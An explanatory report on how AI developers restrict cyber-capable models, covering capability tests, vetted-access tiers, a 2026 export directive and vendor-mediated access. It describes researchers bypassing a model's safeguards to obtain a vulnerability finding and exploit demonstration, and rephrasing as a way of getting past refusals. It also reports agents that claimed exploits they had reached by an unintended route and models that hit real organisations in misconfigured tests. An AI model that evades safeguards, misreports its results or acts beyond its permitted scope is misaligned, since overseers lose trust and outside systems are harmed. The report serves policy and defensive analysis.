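# Restricting Access to Cyber-Capable AI Models by Routing Use Through Approved Security Vendors

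## Why finding a software flaw and attacking it take the same skill

A cyber-capable AI model can find serious flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Security teams want such models so that they can find the weak points in their own systems before an intruder does. The developers, which train and host the models, are wary of giving out access because an intruder could use the same model to attack somebody else's systems. Since mid-2026, two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered a compromise in which a security vendor they have approved (the partner) operates the model. The organisation that buys the vendor's product or service (the customer) receives a finding, an alert or a repair, but never writes instructions to the model.

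Whether that precaution makes sense depends on how much defence and attack rely on the same knowledge. This knowledge overlaps for much of the work, but not all of it.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability, at worst to gain control of the whole machine. A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw is real. It may be a full exploit, but often it only crashes the program. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix yet, frequently because the maker doesn't know about it. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch, though many users have not installed it.

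### The life of a vulnerability

A typical software flaw might be a mistake in the Linux kernel that lets anyone with an ordinary account take over the whole machine. The kernel is the core program that controls access to a machine's resources, and it runs under Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for decades, as *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports. Defenders and attackers search the same code for the same mistakes, either by reading it or by feeding the program odd input until it misbehaves. Both do well to start with the parts that an outsider can reach.

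A search for flaws produces many false leads, so somebody has to validate each candidate by triggering it on a test machine and checking whether it does what the finder thinks. This is slow. The researcher who found the 23-year-old flaw had hundreds more candidates in Linux than he could report, because a human had to sort through them first. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a project in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce the evidence for what AI models find, compare it with the software's documentation, discard duplicates and reassess how serious each flaw is. They do this before a maintainer, one of the programmers in charge of the code, hears of the flaw. An attacker can skip the duplicates and the paperwork but still has to reproduce the flaw, because one that nobody can trigger is useless for an attack.

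Defenders often want an exploit, even though writing one is the step that looks most like an attack. Maintainers have long queues of repairs, and they can learn little from a crash alone about how urgent a repair is. OpenAI's researchers wrote exploits for a flaw in Brotli, a compression format, to show that it could let an attacker run code remotely in the affected applications, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A security team may also use an exploit to break into its own server and learn what an intruder could do once inside. After a repair, the team can run the exploit against the patched program, where it should fail. If it still works, the patch did not fix the cause.

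Defenders and attackers do the same work until disclosure, when they have the same knowledge of the flaw but use it differently. The defender reports it to the maintainer, usually in private, with the evidence and perhaps a proposed patch, while the attacker keeps it secret or sells it. Unlike an attacker, whoever then fixes the flaw must also understand what else depends on the faulty code, so that the repair does not break it.

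A patch protects users only once they install it, and until then attackers can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the patch. Turning a patch into an exploit used to be slow. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Anthropic then gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model released only to selected organisations, and the model built 8 working exploits without human help. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not available, it built 8 more, each of which gave a user with few rights full control. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they are relevant to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's current advice that every organisation should deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, as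 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Up to the point of disclosure, a defender needs the same knowledge as an attacker, which is why people call the skill dual-use. A developer cannot easily train a model in only the defensive use of this skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its strength in programming, because a model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its flaws. The model also reduces the expertise its user needs. Anthropic says that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that allow remote control of a machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

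The overlap has limits. A real attack also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, according to Anthropic's N-day study. A model can also be more useful to defenders than to attackers, or the reverse. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model of July 2026, as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. Each new model has to be tested to see whether this still holds.

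### What current models can do

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models in two ways. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a single system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a series of steps across a whole practice network. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

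AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, a level at which no model had solved any task before April 2025. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", where the April version had got stuck. OpenAI reports 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 7 of 10 for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, though with ten attempts per model a difference of one means little.

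Nobody defended the network in The Last Ones, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would make progress against a well-defended network. Results kept improving up to the largest budget AISI allowed, 100 million tokens (the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for a model's work). *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion from this result that if more spending keeps producing more exploits, a system's owner has to outspend its attackers in the search for them. The argument assumes that both sides can buy the same model, and a developer can influence whether they can.

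AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published the result for the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build and secure, and unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker to find. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated defences on individual machines. A model starts with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and has to gain administrative control of those in the research department. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both general-purpose OpenAI models, solved it in every run they completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

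GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at AISI's hardened cyber range, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

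AISI attached many caveats to the result. It ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public would not get the same performance from the released versions. No human team responded to alarms, one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The test may also understate what the models can do, because AISI did not try bigger budgets or have a human direct them. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", a phrase that The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes. The comparison between the models seems the firmest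 part, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages on the range and still failed every time.

In November 2026, OpenAI published results from its own tests of finding and exploiting flaws in real software. The tests used the model announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber*, a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security research. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had already used several generations of earlier AI models to harden the browser, but many serious flaws remained. The model also identified 30 known Firefox issues that were more severe than previously reported, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

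In the Linux test described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, one automated run discovered, validated and exploited flaws in the kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) sets out the stages. AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, first picked out the roughly 7% of the code that matters for security and that a user with few rights can reach. Others found 2,308 suspected flaws in that code within 12 hours. Triage agents then spent 30 hours reproducing 1,724 of these on isolated test machines. A last group wrote working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, against machines with the normal protections of a Linux system switched on. Each exploit gives an ordinary account "root" access, the highest level of control.

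Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for 166 flaws on the same testing system.

The agents' work still needed human checking. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check. Repair was also slower than discovery. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had a patch in the main kernel and another 43 had one in staging, the step before. OpenAI's system had drafted a patch for every flaw, but the company temporarily held working exploits for more than 800 flaws without a finished fix. An attacker with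 the same model and budget could have built up the same stock and would not have reported the flaws.

OpenAI itself reported the Linux figures, including the count of unknown flaws and the cost. It also reported the model's score of 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a remote target. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. The Firefox result has better support, since Mozilla rated the flaws and has shipped fixes for many of them, and the kernel maintainers' patches confirm part of the Linux list. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a testing firm that worked with OpenAI, also found improvement in the general-purpose model. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. None of these results amounts to a complete attack on a defended organisation. The Linux exploits all require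 an existing account on the machine, so each supplies one step in an attack, though that step used to require scarce expertise.

### Four choices for the developer

Developers can train a model to refuse requests, but the model keeps the underlying skill. OpenAI built a benchmark of requests that involve exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95% of them, while the ordinary guarded version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). The leading models also refuse requests from defenders, many of whom have complained about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

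A developer can release the model to everyone but train it to refuse to help with attacks, usually adding a misuse classifier (a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and flags or blocks suspected misuse). This also blocks legitimate security work, because a tester's request often looks like an intruder's.

The developer can give vetted users direct access. It checks who they are and what they need the model for, and they then write instructions to the model and read its full answers. They often get a permissive model, one trained or configured to refuse fewer cyber requests, as in OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

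An AI developer can offer mediated access, in which an approved vendor or service firm runs the model. Customers get only selected outputs, either through a product or from the vendor's or firm's staff. OpenAI, for example, lets companies such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into security products and managed services.

The developer can also keep the model for its own staff only, who may still use it to find flaws and report them. Attackers then have to steal the model or wait for a comparable one, and defenders elsewhere get only the help the developer chooses to share.

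## Which users may use the strongest cyber models directly

A partner that runs a model for its customers must first get its own access, through schemes that also serve independent researchers and companies' in-house security teams.

The reasoning behind these schemes predates the models they cover. In June 2025, policy researchers proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use a cyber-capable model so that it helps defenders more than attackers. They criticized developers for deciding on access based on the harm a capability could do, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. They argued that refusing everyone leaves defenders more vulnerable, because attackers can soon use free models that are slightly behind the best ones.

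The researchers described three approaches, which a developer can mix. Under Promote Access, the developer tries to reach as many defenders as possible, for instance by publishing the model or subsidising its use. This suits capabilities that carry little risk or that anyone can already get elsewhere. Under Manage Access, the developer identifies its users and controls what each can do. Checking applicants takes effort, so the researchers suggested giving priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers and security firms. Deny by Default is meant for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a user the offensive power of a state. Only a few defenders get access or, in the extreme case, only the developer and governments. Others can still benefit if someone with access uses the model to test their systems.

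Whether a defender gets direct access depends on both the model and the defender. The developer estimates how much the model, and anything others could build on it, would help attack and defence. It also rates the defender's maturity (its ability to use the model securely) and its criticality (how much its work matters to other people's security or to society). In general, a more capable model calls for a more mature defender. But maturity and criticality often don't go together. A hospital may be critical and still have hardly any security staff, so a rule that limits the model to mature defenders can exclude an organisation with a great deal to lose. Mediated access is one way to reach such an organisation.

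### What a developer can change for a trusted user

A developer can block requests before the model answers them, monitor them and step in later, or train the model to refuse less. Anthropic relied heavily on blocking in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strictest safeguards Anthropic had applied to date, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations for defensive work.

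According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the misuse classifiers on Fable 5 block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by setting the classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may only unlock an answer that was harmless anyway.

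When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That average includes people who never ask about security, so the share is presumably much higher for security researchers.

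Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users found the safeguards "overly broad". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work might be diverted from Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic argues that the wide margin let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone. It widened the margin further at the end of June, when it retrained a classifier to stop a newly reported jailbreak. It admitted that the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

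A classifier that only monitors lets the answer through and flags the exchange for later review. The user can work without interruption, but the developer may learn of misuse only after the model has helped. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep a record of what users ask. This conflicts with the zero data retention that some companies insist on, under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers.

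OpenAI moved partway towards monitoring in August 2026 by introducing an access tier called Daybreak Blue. For approved users, it removed the system that screens and blocks cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but continued to monitor their accounts. Anthropic combines blocking and monitoring for the security professionals it has vetted. It blocks fewer of their requests, and people review the flags that automated systems raise. Because the cloud service Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this review, Anthropic withholds the arrangement from most Bedrock customers.

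Removing the outer block does not remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of a benchmark of advanced requests with Daybreak Blue, compared with 1.5% with full safeguards. Nearly all the resistance to such requests therefore comes from the model's own training, and a user needs a permissive model such as GPT-5.6 Cyber to get past it. The benchmark contains only high-risk requests, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

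OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, though permissive, completed 57.3% of the same requests, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing them. In response, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse less. But such a model does little to stop the wrong person from misusing an approved account, so its safety depends much more on how the developer chooses and monitors users.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

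OpenAI started by checking identity when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals went through an automated check, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. Willison (2026) points out in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that individuals had to submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. Individuals who passed met fewer refusals on OpenAI's existing models.

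In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer cyber requests. The model could also analyse software without its source code, using the compiled form in which most programs reach their users. OpenAI first offered it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and warned that they might not get zero data retention.

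In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the next permissive model. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the three levels the programme then had: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. In August, OpenAI reorganised the two upper levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

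Blue is the tier OpenAI recommends to most security teams. It covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a patch works. Organisations and individuals can both apply. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so neither a valid ID nor a commercial contract guarantees approval.

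Red is for authorised penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), exploit development and similar research. Only organisations can apply, though a few individuals have access as exceptions. Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, the newer model that found the 81 Firefox flaws, requires separate approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified.

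OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its strongest general models for Red users but not for Blue users. In late November 2026, Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some other models, but had the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that solved AISI's hardest practice network. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

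In OpenAI's own tests, the permissive GPT-5.6 Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access also did better than Cyber on a difficult exploit-writing test under the standard step limit. A team that mainly finds and repairs flaws in its own code may therefore lose little by staying with Blue.

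After approval for either tier, an administrator still has to enable the looser safeguards for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user who signs in through ChatGPT has to turn them on before making a request. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not pass their access on to customers, and OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

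### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview to the short list of organisations in Project Glasswing, its initiative to secure widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

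On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries. The criterion for membership is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group added suppliers of power, water, healthcare and hardware, as well as vendors whose software many other organisations use. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

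This is close to Deny by Default, with criticality as the main test for entry and security as a further condition. Anthropic called the arrangement temporary and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later, the Fable 5 release made the model public by blocking much security work, including work that defenders need, so it did not solve the safeguards problem.

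Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. At first it offered a single level of access and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the program would add Mythos and described plans to build Mythos 5 into partners' products. In October, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

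Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms in force at the beginning of December. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability validation. It is open to security teams and to individuals such as open-source maintainers and people who earn bug bounties by reporting flaws. Individuals prove their identity with a government ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their registration details and confirm that they use basic account protections.

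Red Team Access permits penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and each may admit up to 75 people. A testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two or more certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work. An in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Security requirements are also stricter and include background checks and limits on outgoing network connections.

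Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that transfer money between banks. Each organisation may admit up to 25 people. It must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews the application with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, because Defense Access suits most operators. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier without a new review for current models, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

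Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and physical damage. Users may still face refusals and blocks on work that their tier permits, which Anthropic says it is trying to reduce.

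Anthropic may turn down a genuine security organisation. The possible reasons listed in its October terms include the risk that somebody could divert the capability or that the law where the organisation operates could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### Google's scheme, and how the three compare

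Google announced its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited access programme that lets governments and trusted partners use Google's cyber defence tools. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced at the end of that month.

The table compares the tiers for vetted users at the start of December 2026, though OpenAI's model list is from late November.

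| Scheme | Who may apply | Models or tools | What approval changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals of defensive work; no change for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval; general models including GPT-6.2 Astra | Access to permissive models, and fewer refusals on general ones |
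| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Fewer blocks on defensive work, including validating vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same models | Also permits penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after review with the US government | The same models | Also permits authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
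| Google: Fairwind | Governments and trusted partners | Google's cyber defence tools | Limited access to the tools |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in what they give their vetted users. OpenAI reserves specially trained models for Red, so a user's tier determines which models are available. Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and adjusts the safeguards by tier. An independent researcher with Defense Access can therefore use Mythos, but not for everything a professional testing firm may use it for.

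### Who should decide

Anthropic argues for giving Mythos Preview first to a small group that maintains the most important software, so that they can find and repair flaws before other companies release similarly capable models. In June it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. One repair in a widely used program can protect millions of people who never use the model, so the number of users is a poor measure of the benefit.

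OpenAI objected to this kind of selection in April, about a week after Glasswing began, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and planned to automate more of the decision so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

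The objection has some merit. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a well-connected company can do that more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but essential program. But identity checks also have limits, because they establish who a person is and make it easier to hold them responsible without showing what they intend to do. For its riskiest models, OpenAI also judges an organisation's purpose and skills, and its separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is a central decision.

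The two companies' policies have since become more alike. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals and aims to answer them in two days, while OpenAI has restricted applications for Red to organisations. Both tend to release a new capability to a small group first and widen access later. Mythos-class models were available to about 50 organisations in April and opened to individual applicants in October, and OpenAI intends to extend looser safeguards on Astra in a similar way. The remaining dispute is mostly about how quickly to widen access and whom to admit first. The US government now has a part in those decisions too.

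### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

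The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is the right one to make because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only gives users capabilities that other models already offer.

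The directive was an "is informed" letter, which can require a company to obtain a licence immediately under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on what US companies may send abroad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreign nationals from all countries, and Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

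It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, not its source code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export regulations, and has said that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release.

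The government would probably answer by pointing to distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to releasing the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. It concludes that the directive's legal basis is "novel and uncertain", but an analysis in Lawfare finds the framework at least "facially plausible". Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export control law unprecedented. One company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

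More than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected publicly that the suspension was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). On 26 June, the government let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

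Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. The government worried that members of the public could get past Fable 5's classifiers, while Mythos 5 went only to organisations the government had approved. For the public release, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Baran reports that Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. OpenAI faced a similar restriction without a published order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6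 to vetted partners.

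## What a customer receives in place of the model

A hospital without access to a cyber-capable model can still buy the results of one. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk is highest when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can then try to steer it towards harmful uses. It said the risk is much lower if users can receive only "specific outputs", such as a patch or a security alert.

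Users normally steer a model by writing an instruction, reading the answer and writing a better instruction. Somebody who wants an exploit can rephrase a request that the model refused, or ask it to take a harmless answer one step further. The products Anthropic describes don't let the customer steer the model this way. Anthropic's example is a repair tool that runs Claude Mythos 5 in the background and shows the customer a list of suggested patches. The customer can accept or reject a patch but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

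### What the steering argument assumes

The argument works if four conditions hold. Misuse must come mainly from the instructions someone gives the model. Customers must be unable to insert their own instructions. The outputs customers receive must be of little use in an attack. The people at the partner or the developer who instruct the model must be trustworthy.

Instructions matter a great deal when a model is permissive, so the main protection is control over who can send them. OpenAI published the responses of four configurations to a short request for a tool that reads a browser's saved cookies without the owner's approval. GPT-5.6 Cyber complied. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without its outer safeguards, and so did the older GPT-5.5-Cyber.

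Limiting what customers see does not restrict what the model does while it works, so the model can still do damage that nobody asked for. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured security tests as the argument for giving customers results rather than letting them prompt the model. That doesn't really follow, because the cause was the test setup, not a malicious customer. A product in which the model probes live systems needs other protections as well.

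The product determines whether customers can insert instructions and whether the outputs are harmless. Some products return one of a few fixed labels, while others accept documents from the customer and return a page of explanation. Mediated access still requires trust in the partner's staff, who direct the model in the customer's place. An intruder who took over a partner's account would have direct access to the model.

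Anthropic gave no figure for how much lower the risk is, and it did not describe a test, such as giving skilled attackers a customer's account and asking them to extract an exploit. The argument is plausible, but for now the main evidence for it is the design of the products.

### OpenAI's partner programme

OpenAI launched its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program on 22 June 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), partners could use GPT-5.5, with the looser safeguards for verified defenders, in the products and services they sell. The partner, not the customer, had direct access to the model. The announcement displayed the logos of 28 companies, including makers of security products such as Okta and Zscaler and consultancies such as EY and KPMG.

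In August, OpenAI let partners apply for the same two tiers as other vetted users, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner and the customer agree on the boundaries of each job, and the partner uses the model and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI lists identity checks, a defined testing scope, logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards that may apply "depending on the work", so a customer can't assume that every partner's offer includes all of them.

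By early September the programme had been renamed the Daybreak Defense Network. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counts more than 35 partner products and services in it. Not all were finished. Elastic, for instance, announced plans to build the models into its security software for sorting alerts, investigating incidents and repairing flaws.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways partners can take part. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into a tool that performs a bounded task and shows the customer "curated outputs". In a managed service, the partner's trained staff stay "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the outcome.

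### A partner's product with the model built in

The security company Sophos is building a product called Exploit Path Verification with OpenAI's models. The product has a narrow output, and its public description is fairly detailed. Scanners give Sophos' customers long lists of vulnerabilities, each with a severity score. The score does not show whether some control blocks the attack, or whether two minor flaws combine into a serious one. Sophos wants the product to determine both for each customer's systems.

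The customer does not write a prompt. Sophos supplies the model with facts about the customer's environment: which machines there are and which patches they have, how their protection software is configured, which parts of the network can reach which, who holds which privileges, and whether a known exploit exists. The model returns one of four verdicts:

- Confirmed Exploitable
- Blocked by a Control
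- Not Reachable
- Insufficient Evidence

It can also identify chains of minor flaws and draft repair tickets. Each verdict comes with its evidence and is labeled as AI-generated, and Sophos' analysts review the results.

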